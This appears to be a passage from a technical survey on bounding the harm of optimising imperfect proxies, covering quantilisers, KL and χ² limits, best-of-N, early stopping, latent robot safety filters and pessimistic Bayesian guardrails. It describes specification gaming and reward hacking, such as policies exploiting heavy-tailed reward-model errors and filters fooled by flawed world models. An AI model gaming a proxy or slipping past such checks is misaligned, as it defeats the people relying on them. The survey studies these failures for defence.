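Write D(x) for the probability of option x under the reference distribution and Q(x) for its probability under the quantiliser. The top group has a total probability of q under D. The quantiliser divides the probabilities in this group by q, so that they add up to one, and gives every other option a probability of zero. No option's probability therefore exceeds D(x)/q. For any harm h(x) that is never negative,

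E_Q[h] = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ Σ D(x)h(x)/q = E_D[h]/q.

If the reference distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1. The proof makes no assumption about the scores, so the bound holds however wrong the surrogate is.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser with the right q. The proof assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make an option worse, and that people's own behaviour does little of this damage on average. *when to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may forget to list some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the score can also leave out benefits, the guarantee may no longer hold. People's behaviour might then look harmless on average because large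 benefits offset large harms, and the quantiliser might select only the harmful part.

A bound of 0.1 may be acceptable if the harm is a scratched robot, but if the harm is a patient's death, it allows one death in ten decisions. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires q = 0.1, which makes the search much weaker.

A quantiliser that chooses one step at a time can be even worse. Suppose an accident requires three particular steps in a row, and people take each step one time in 100, so they cause the accident once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 at every step could take all three with certainty, because it can make each step up to 100 times as likely. Applying the quantiliser to whole plans avoids this, but requires a distribution of whole plans.

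The bound is also useless if the reference distribution is unsafe. In the running example, 100 attractive options are unsafe and 900 duller ones are safe. A reference distribution that makes every option equally likely has a 10 per cent chance of harm. The top tenth by performance are all unsafe, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 always picks an unsafe option.

The quantiliser does much better if it chooses only from the predicted safe set, which has about 882 options, two or three of which are wrongly predicted to be safe. A random choice from the best-performing tenth of this set is unsafe about 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a search that takes the best option. However, the quantiliser nearly always returns one of the less impressive options.

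Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and when trained with an ordinary optimiser, it learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations, and they outperformed the optimiser on all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of the three tasks, a pinball game, where quantilisers did worse than imitation. The guarantee assumes exact sampling from the top group, whereas these quantilisers had to learn from a limited number of recordings. With q = 0.25, only 95 of the 380 pinball recordings remain.

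### What KL and χ² limits allow

Most limits on language models apply to an average over answers. Let P(x) be the probability that the trained model gives answer x, and D(x) the probability under the reference model. The two common measures of distance are

KL = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/D(x))

χ² = ½(C − 1), where C = Σ P(x)·(P(x)/D(x)).

A quantiliser limits the largest ratio P/D. The χ² divergence depends on the average ratio, C, and the KL divergence depends on the average logarithm of the ratio. Because the logarithm grows slowly, KL hardly penalises a very large ratio.

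To compare them, suppose one reference answer in 1,000 is harmful. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a largest ratio and an average ratio of 100, and a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. The table shows how likely harm can become if developers cap only one of these quantities at the quantiliser's value.

| Quantity limited | Limit | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 10% |
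| Average ratio (χ²) | 100 | 32% |
| Average log ratio (KL) | 4.6 | 75% |

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the reference model usually depends on KL divergence. A divergence of only 0.1 still allows the chance of harm to rise from 0.1 per cent to almost 4 per cent.

### High scores at almost no KL cost

The problem is worse for quantities with no upper limit, such as a reward model's score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the reference model's outputs have a heavy tail (one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential), some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

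The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and make answers that score above t more likely, until their total probability is c/t. Each contributes a score of at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t)·log(1/p),

where p is the reference model's probability of a score above t. With an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t and the cost stays near c. With a heavy tail it grows more slowly, so the cost falls to zero as t rises.

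In the next table, c = 10, so the average score rises by at least 10 in every row. The power-law tail has p = 1/t³ and the exponential tail has p = exp(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL, exponential tail | KL, power-law tail | χ², power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.1 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 50 million |

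In the last row, one answer in 100,000 has an enormous score and the rest are ordinary. If true quality has a light tail, a KL divergence this small barely changes its average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy is no worse than the reference model. The consequences could be more serious for a safety constraint. If the reference model is unsafe on average, a few answers with extremely high estimated margins could raise the average estimate enough to satisfy the constraint, while the model still behaves almost exactly as before.

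The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true quality of the best policy rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. The scores that one model gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model were close to normally distributed. A search for answers with extreme scores found one that scored about 1.9 points above the average. That answer was so improbable that giving it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02. A more thorough search might find worse cases. Light tails also do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall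 under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that case depended on quality.

### A guarantee for best-of-N

The last column of the table shows why χ² gives better protection. The policies that KL hardly penalises have a huge χ² divergence, because they make very rare answers many times more likely.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a guarantee. Let e(x) be the size of the reward model's error on answer x, and ε² the average of e(x)² over the reference model's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

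E_P[e] = E_D[(P/D)·e] ≤ √(E_D[(P/D)²]·E_D[e²]) = √C·ε.

So a policy's average error is at most √C times ε, the typical error on ordinary answers. Its average true safety margin is therefore at least its average estimated margin minus √C·ε. If C = 100, the average estimated margin must be at least 10ε to guarantee that the average true margin isn't negative. Ordinary test error is weak evidence about an unrestricted search, but limiting C makes it useful.

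ε² still has to be measured accurately. If one answer in 100,000 has an error of 1,000, it adds 10 to ε², and a test on 1,000 answers will miss it 99 per cent of the time. If the error has such a heavy tail that ε² is infinite, the guarantee gives no finite bound. Huang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming scores have a fixed range.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, so C is at most N and the average error is at most √N·ε. With scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.1 for four answers and 0.5 for a hundred. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss grows in proportion to √N·ε, apart from logarithmic factors. A small N avoids the reward model's errors but may not produce a good answer to choose from, so N has to control both the effort and the risk.

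Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the two. It approximates the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the χ² divergence, which is

P(x) = D(x)·max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β).

Here r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The program draws N answers to estimate λ. It then draws more answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and stops at the first one it accepts.

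Under a KL penalty, the corresponding policy multiplies D(x) by exp(r̂(x)/β), up to a normalising constant. With β = 0.1, overestimating an answer's score by 1 multiplies its weight by about 22,000 under KL, whereas under χ² it adds 10 to the ratio of the policy's probability to D(x).

Let C* be the average ratio of some good policy that the developers would like to match. Huang and colleagues prove that their method falls short of it by at most a constant times

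√C*·ε + βC* + ε²/β.

N does not appear in the guarantee, so once N is large enough, drawing more answers cannot make the guarantee worse. Setting β = ε/√C* makes all three terms equal to √C*·ε, and no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Developers rarely know ε or C*, so they have to tune β by experiment. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off.

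Like a limit on average cost, the guarantee concerns the average answer, so some answers can still be unsafe.

### Stopping early

Another way to limit a search is to stop it early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this is necessary. They generated small simulated worlds, including grids and random networks, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies increasingly different from it. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxies harder.

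Their explanation is geometric. A policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. Training starts from a point inside the shape and moves it in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise until the point reaches a side. After that, the point can only move along the side, which may lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising.

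Suppose the developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and training's current direction. The angle between that direction and the true reward is then at most φ + θ, so the true reward cannot fall as long as φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ. The proxy's rate of gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so training should stop when this rate drops below sin θ times its maximum. That threshold is half the maximum rate for θ = 30 degrees and 17 per cent of it for θ = 10 degrees.

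The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, when the actual true reward would usually have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgements. Even with the correct angle, the rule guarantees only that training does not lower the true reward, so a policy that starts out unsafe may still be unsafe when training stops.

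### Limits over several stages of training

Developers often train a model in stages and use the result of one stage as the reference for the next, so the limits multiply. If each of two stages can make an answer at most 100 times as likely, the final model can give it up to 10,000 times as often as the original did.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a strict limit in the first stage of training can increase the damage in the second. They used DPO to train a language model on a fixed set of comparisons, with three strengths of the penalty β that keeps it near its reference model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured damage by adding up the amounts by which relative growth in the reward models' score exceeded relative growth in accuracy.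 The total was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

This is weak evidence. Three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two stages. The measure is fragile too, because it divides by the starting values and counts only positive gaps. With the weakest penalty, the gap fell to about −3 million at one point, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero.

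The proposed explanation does not fit the results well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong penalty reduces the variety of the model's answers, measured by entropy, and that this leads to answers on which the reward models are unreliable. But the three versions had almost the same entropy after the first stage, between about 0.81 and 0.82, and the derivation in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with β, which contradicts the argument. Disagreement between the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, although the answers moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data. Finding out whether the effect is real would require repeating each setting several times with the same penalty in the second stage.

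## Robot safety filters built on learned world models

The limits in the previous section constrain a search as a whole, but a robot can also check each action just before carrying it out. A safety filter is a program that lets an action through if the robot could still avoid failure afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with an action from a fallback policy. Traditional filters rely on equations of motion that engineers write by hand. Such equations are hard to write for a bag of sweets that spills when a robot arm pulls it up too fast, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter on a learned world model. The world model is then a surrogate, and its errors carry over to the filter.

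### One decision, step by step

The world model has three parts, which engineers train on recordings of the robot. An encoder compresses camera images into a latent state z, a list of several hundred numbers. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier ℓ(z) gives a positive number if the state looks safe and a negative one if it looks like a failure. The engineers then train a safety value, which apart from a discount factor used in training is

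V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted state after the action. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot would meet from z onwards if it did its best to stay safe, so the estimated margin ĝ of a proposed action is V(z′). Each decision runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the latest images into z.
2. The task policy, or a person steering the arm, proposes an action.
3. The transition model predicts z′.
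4. The filter calculates V(z′).
5. If V(z′) is above a small threshold δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, with the action it rates as safest.

Suppose the arm is about to yank the bag. In the predicted next state, nothing has spilled and ℓ is 0.4, but even the best action after that leads to a state where ℓ is −0.1. The value is therefore −0.1, so the filter intervenes while the sweets are still in the bag.

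The filter reduced failures by 64 per cent compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. But Nakamura and colleagues caution that it can only try to avoid failure in the robot's own "representation of the world".

An error in the transition model can make a dangerous proposal look safe, and it can also corrupt the fallback. Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, selection error can enter the fallback's choices at every step of the predicted future.

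### The car that jumped out of danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training recordings never showed the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicted the outcome of actions that drove the car into it, the car in the predicted images jumped from the failure region to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction approves the actions.

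Their remedy, UNISafe, counts a prediction as a failure if an ensemble diverges on it. Five small networks, or ten for the car, learn to predict the next latent state from the current state and the action. The program measures their divergence u in a way that leaves out the noise they all expect. The margin of a state becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant, so the margin turns negative once u exceeds the threshold ε. Because V looks ahead, the fallback policy also avoids states from which every route leads into unfamiliar territory.

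The ensemble has to evaluate the action as well as the state, because the car looks ordinary after its jump. In one test where the recordings contained no failures, a filter that checked only whether the latent state was typical accepted 44 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 5 per cent for the ensemble filter.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on held-out recordings. In the simulations, at least 95 per cent of new recordings of the same kind should have at least 95 per cent of their steps below ε. This limits false alarms, but because the calibration recordings contain only familiar behaviour, it does not limit how often a dangerous prediction stays below the threshold.

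The table gives the share of attempts that ended in failure.

| Task | No filter | Filter without ensemble | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 181 difficult starting positions | – | 37% | 18% |
| Pulling a block from a stack, policy trained by trial and error | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| The same, policy trained by imitation | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Real Jenga tower, replays of 50 recorded collapses | – | 82% | 8% |

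In the third row, the filter without an ensemble did worse than no filter. A fallback that picks actions wrongly rated as safe would have this effect, and Seo and colleagues found that the plain filter proposed unsafe actions whose safety it overestimated. With the imitation policy, UNISafe left 28 per cent of attempts unfinished, compared with 4 per cent without a filter, and raised successes only from 52 to 57 per cent. The Jenga replays used fixed sequences of actions, so they tested whether the filter would intervene in time but not whether anyone could still finish the game.

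The ensemble helps more when the data has larger gaps. When the car's data combined 1,000 expert drives with 50 random ones, UNISafe classified states much more accurately than the plain filter, but with 500 random drives the two were equally accurate.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the ensemble members share, and world models can produce such errors when they predict many steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-style world models, the type that UNISafe uses, on four simulated tasks. They compared predictions up to 50 steps ahead with what the simulator did under the same actions. The errors kept growing, but disagreement stayed low from familiar starting states, and from unfamiliar ones it started high and soon fell to the same level. The predicted states seemed to drift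 back to regions with plenty of training data, where the ensemble members make similar predictions even though the real robot would be somewhere else. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave.

Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter. UNISafe partly protects against this drift because it marks a whole path as a failure if any single step has high disagreement. This does not help when the path starts in familiar states and the disagreement never rises.

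In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 car drives without a slippery patch, then added a patch that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's ensemble had learned only the normal speed, and its disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

They also tried the filter from Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, which adapts its switching threshold during use based on the gap between the safety value and the target used to train it. This gap stayed at zero for several steps after the car reached the patch, and the car crashed. The value and its target came from the same wrong model, so they could match while both were wrong about the car.

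### Using the errors the robot observes

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly. After each step, it calculates the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses past distances to set a radius q, which tends to widen after an error larger than q and to shrink after smaller ones. The estimated margin of the next action is then the worst safety value near the predicted state ẑ:

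ĝ = min V(z) over all z within min(q, q_max) of ẑ.

Suppose the threshold δ is 0.15, and V is 0.5 at the predicted state and falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance from that state. A radius of 1 gives a margin of 0.3, so the action passes, but a radius of 2 gives a margin of 0.1, so the fallback takes over. In the car test, the observed error rose sharply on the slippery patch, and the filter turned the car away in time.

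The cap q_max comes from held-out recordings. It keeps the filter from considering latent states that correspond to nothing physical. A theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius, provided the new episode is exchangeable with those recordings. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the limit in 95 per cent of episodes is

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

of the T steps, which is 47 per cent for an episode of 100 steps. With the settings for the real arm, it is 62 per cent, and it holds in only 75 per cent of episodes. The theorem also concerns prediction errors, and a large prediction error is not the same thing as an accident. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can break exchangeability. So can a change in the environment. The cap reflects errors on the normal floor, so if the errors on a slippery one are larger than q_max, the radius cannot grow to match them.

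The UNISafe filter assumes that ensemble members will disagree where the model is wrong, while Cao and Bansal assume for their filter that recent errors indicate the size of the next one.

| | UNISafe | Observed-error filter |
|---|---|---|
| Car on the slippery patch | Collides | Avoids the obstacle |
| Simulated arm, altered timing or delayed images | Fewest failures, but often stalls | Most successes |
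| Real arm, sudden forceful throw | Many rescues | Many rescues |
| Real arm, delayed images | At most half as many rescues | Most rescues |
| Time per decision | 17 ms | 40 ms |

The real arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A rescue means that the filter prevented the failure in a recorded attempt. Each method was tested on only 20 failed recordings per condition. The observed-error filter was better overall in these tests, though not in every one.

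At the start of an episode, the filter uses the full radius q_max, which allows for errors as large as most of those in the calibration recordings. The radius shrinks as accurate predictions accumulate, so the filter may be least cautious just before the robot reaches its first slippery patch, and it judges the first bad prediction there with a small radius. This was acceptable for the car because the danger built up over several steps, but a single bad push could break a vase before the filter can adjust.

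### Dangers that the encoder leaves out

The observed error is also a comparison between two latent states, so it cannot reveal anything the encoder discards. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter failed in 85 per cent of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but never with an added infrared camera. A simple classifier reading the ordinary camera's latent state had been 87 per cent accurate, but most of the data were safe. Its accuracy was only 63 per cent when safe and unsafe cases counted equally.

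Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Latent Safety Filters* that such a failure can be undetectable. A simple version of their example has a visible quantity that stays at zero and a hidden quantity w, and the true margin is g = 1 − w. If w starts at 0, it stays there and the system is always safe. If w starts at 0.01 and doubles every second, g is negative after seven seconds and keeps falling. The encoder keeps only the visible quantity, so both cases produce the same latent states and actions. The world model predicts those states perfectly, and no check that uses only those states can distinguish the two cases.

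Mootz and colleagues show that a filter can stay safe when the hidden quantity cannot drift far, provided it keeps two extra margins. One covers the world model's error, and the other covers the most that the true safety margin can vary between situations with the same latent state. Calculating the second margin requires the true state, which engineers seldom have.

### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

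A filter that cannot distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones can still prevent accidents by refusing both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions this rules out, using recorded actions with safe or unsafe outcomes. They group the records into cells with similar latent states and actions, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe records whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

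Now take a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions. It has to refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions there. Therefore

share of safe actions refused ≥ overlap,

and a filter that refuses exactly those cells achieves equality. Here is a small example:

| Cell | Safe records | Unsafe records | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
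| A | 40 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 30 | 1 | Refuse |
| C | 20 | 4 | Refuse |
| D | 10 | 15 | Refuse |

The overlap is 60 per cent, because 60 of the 100 safe records are in cells B, C and D. Half of that overlap is due to a single unsafe record in cell B. If the engineers tolerate missing that record, one of 20, the filter needs to refuse only 30 per cent of the safe records. If they instead find an encoder that places that record in a cell with just two safe ones, the overlap falls to 32 per cent with no misses.

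The overlap also depends on cell size, ranging from 100 per cent with a single cell to zero with one cell per record, so it is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so it may do better than the bound.

Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and the filter can brake it. A randomly placed block is visible only in the camera images. The first design uses the latent state of the planner's world model. In the second, the world model also learns to predict safety during training. The third adds a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The team set each filter's threshold so it would accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

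| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of goals, but 37 per cent of runs ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. With the separate encoder, 6 per cent ended against a wall and 1 per cent against the block.

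All three filters came close to the 2 per cent target, but the first accepted 15 per cent of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. It offset these errors by making fewer with the walls, which it could infer from the ball's position. The calibration used random actions, so the 2 per cent does not apply to the runs with the planner. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the calibration to those runs for future work, along with tests beyond this one maze and world model.

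### Exploring with a known safe policy

These filters learn from recordings and then stay fixed, apart from their thresholds and radii. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let a robot go on learning while a cautious policy, known to be safe, stands by. Their method, SOOPER, gives each episode a cost budget d. At step t it lets the learner take action a in state s only if

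cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and following the safe policy from then on. It adds a penalty of λσ at every predicted step, where σ is the world model's uncertainty. The estimated margin ĝ is whatever remains of the budget.

Ignoring the discount, suppose the budget is 20 and the robot has used 8. An action with Q = 9 brings the total to 17 and is allowed. One with Q = 14 would bring it to 22, so the safe policy takes over.

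SOOPER calculates Q for one known policy, whereas the latent filters assume that the robot will find the safest possible action later. The calculation of Q therefore contains no maximum over actions through which errors could enter. The learner still searches the world model for rewarding plans that pass the check. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, because data from them improve the model. In training, a simulated episode ends when the safe policy would take over, and the learner is credited with a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn. This encourages it to find plans that do better than the safe policy without triggering a takeover.

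Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ here is the permitted chance of failure), the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The proof assumes the world model is calibrated, meaning that the robot's true motion lies within βσ of the prediction for every state and action. It also requires known limits on the slope and complexity of the motion, the same kind of numbers that engineers struggle to supply for SafeOpt. Finally, the safe policy must stay within the budget under every motion that the initial knowledge allows.

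The proof requires a large penalty. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, a noise level of 0.1, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, λ is about 5,900, so an uncertainty of 0.01 at one step adds 59 to the estimated cost. In the experiments, σ was the spread of an ensemble of neural networks. If the networks share an error, that spread can be too small for the proof's assumption to hold.

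SOOPER nevertheless stayed within its cost limits on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the physics used to train the safe policy. The team also ran it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car's reward rose to roughly twice that of the safe policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. The guarantee limits only the expected cost, so it would still allow the car to hit a tyre occasionally.

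## Pessimism over whole hypotheses, and its limits for capable agents

SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to each step its world model predicts. An agent can instead keep several complete theories of how the world works, predict the result of a whole plan under each one, and judge the plan by the worst result. The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a spill has made one of two corridors slippery, and a robot does not know which. A route through both corridors crosses one slippery floor under either theory, but a method that is pessimistic about each corridor separately would count two.

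Each theory also predicts a result for every possible plan. If the true theory is among those the agent considers, the worst prediction for any plan is never better than that plan's true result. The search then has no overestimates to exploit, as with a valid bound in SafeOpt.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent on this principle. Its theories are world-models, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. Every world-model starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as observations arrive. The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

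1. It takes the world-models with the highest weights until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total.
2. For each policy, it calculates the expected future reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure, the pessimistic value.
3. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much that mentor would earn in that world.
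5. If the mentor's figure beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows the policy from step 3.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some small positive number. A reward of 0 is therefore worse than anything the agent will experience.

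Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as an explosion at a factory. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior weight of one particular false world-model. In this model, the world behaves exactly as it really does until E happens, and the reward is zero forever afterwards. The proof has four steps:

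1. Until E happens, the false model and the true one make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights.
2. The true model seldom loses much weight. The chance that its weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.
3. The false model's weight therefore probably stays above 1 − β. The models that the agent ignores have a combined weight below 1 − β, so the false model cannot be one of them.
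4. Under the false model, an action that causes E earns nothing from then on. Its pessimistic value is zero, so the agent either finds something better or leaves the decision to the mentor.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it in advance. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk to 1 per cent requires a β of 99.999999 per cent.

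No value of β protects against every new event, because the exact sequence of the agent's observations is always new. The protection covers only events for which w is large enough, which may exclude a disaster that takes a long description. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent this cautious would be unlikely to cure a disease for the first time unless its mentor took the decisive step. Once the mentor has caused E, the theorem no longer provides protection against the agent causing it again.

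In the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and ½, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter do not prove how long this takes, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of world-models.

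### A cautious bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar idea for a guardrail, a program that checks each action another system proposes. They compare the approach to consulting a committee of experts, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. Acting on the most alarming forecast is safe, because the correct expert's forecast cannot be worse. The guardrail excludes experts whose theories fit the data too poorly.

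Suppose a controller proposes to raise the temperature of a chemical reactor, and the engineers accept at most a 5 per cent probability of harm. Three theories started with equal weight, and sensor readings have since changed the weights.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor is sound | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| A valve is worn | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
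| Any change to the controls causes an explosion | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 3.7 per cent. This leaves an estimated safety margin of 1.3 percentage points, so the action passes. If the valve is worn, the true margin is −15 points and the action is falsely safe.

The cautious rule keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.05, it keeps the worn-valve theory, because 9 per cent is more than a twentieth of 99 per cent, and drops the explosion theory. The highest probability of harm under the remaining theories is 20 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the action.

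With α = 0.005, the guardrail also keeps the explosion theory, so it blocks every change to the controls. If nobody else changes them, the controller may never get the observation that would disprove the theory.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm for any action at any time. The proof uses the same fact about the true theory's weight as Cohen and Hutter's. In the example, each theory has a prior weight of one third, so α = 0.05 gives a confidence of about 85 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent requires α below 0.0033. The guardrail then has to keep the explosion theory, so it allows no change.

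A simpler rule uses only the theory with the largest product in the last column, which here is the worn valve. If the true theory has weight p and harm probability h, and the chosen theory has p′ and h′, then p′h′ ≥ ph. Once the true theory has the highest weight, p is at least p′, so h′ is at least h. The true theory eventually gets the highest weight when the data are independent draws from one source, but the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

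Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and the rewards depended on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 possibilities. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, but as α approached one it seldom blocked any and the agent often died. Intermediate values gave similar results to using the average probability of harm, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. For actions with a true 50 per cent chance of explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. The theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds 1/1,024, the prior weight of each pattern.

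Limiting the risk of each action may also be too weak a safeguard over a long series of actions. Even a guardrail using the true pattern allowed many deaths when the limit was 10 per cent, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

Both theorems require the true theory to have some prior weight. If the delivery robot considers only straight lines as theories of its safety margin, its tests at low speed move nearly all the weight to lines that put the speed limit near 4.2 metres per second instead of 2. With enough tests, even the line with the lowest speed limit among these barely differs from the rest.

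Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered, the weight gathers on the theories closest to it in KL divergence. But a theory can be close to the truth on the kind of data the agent has collected and very wrong about actions the agent has not tried. More data of the same kind then makes the agent more confident without making it safer.

In a complex world, it is hard to see how designers could make sure that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one. The world contains the agent, its computer and the people who react to it, so a complete theory of the world would not fit inside that computer. Observations could not confirm that the list includes the truth either, since a theory that has predicted everything so far may fail at the next step. Measurements likewise cannot confirm SafeOpt's norm limit.

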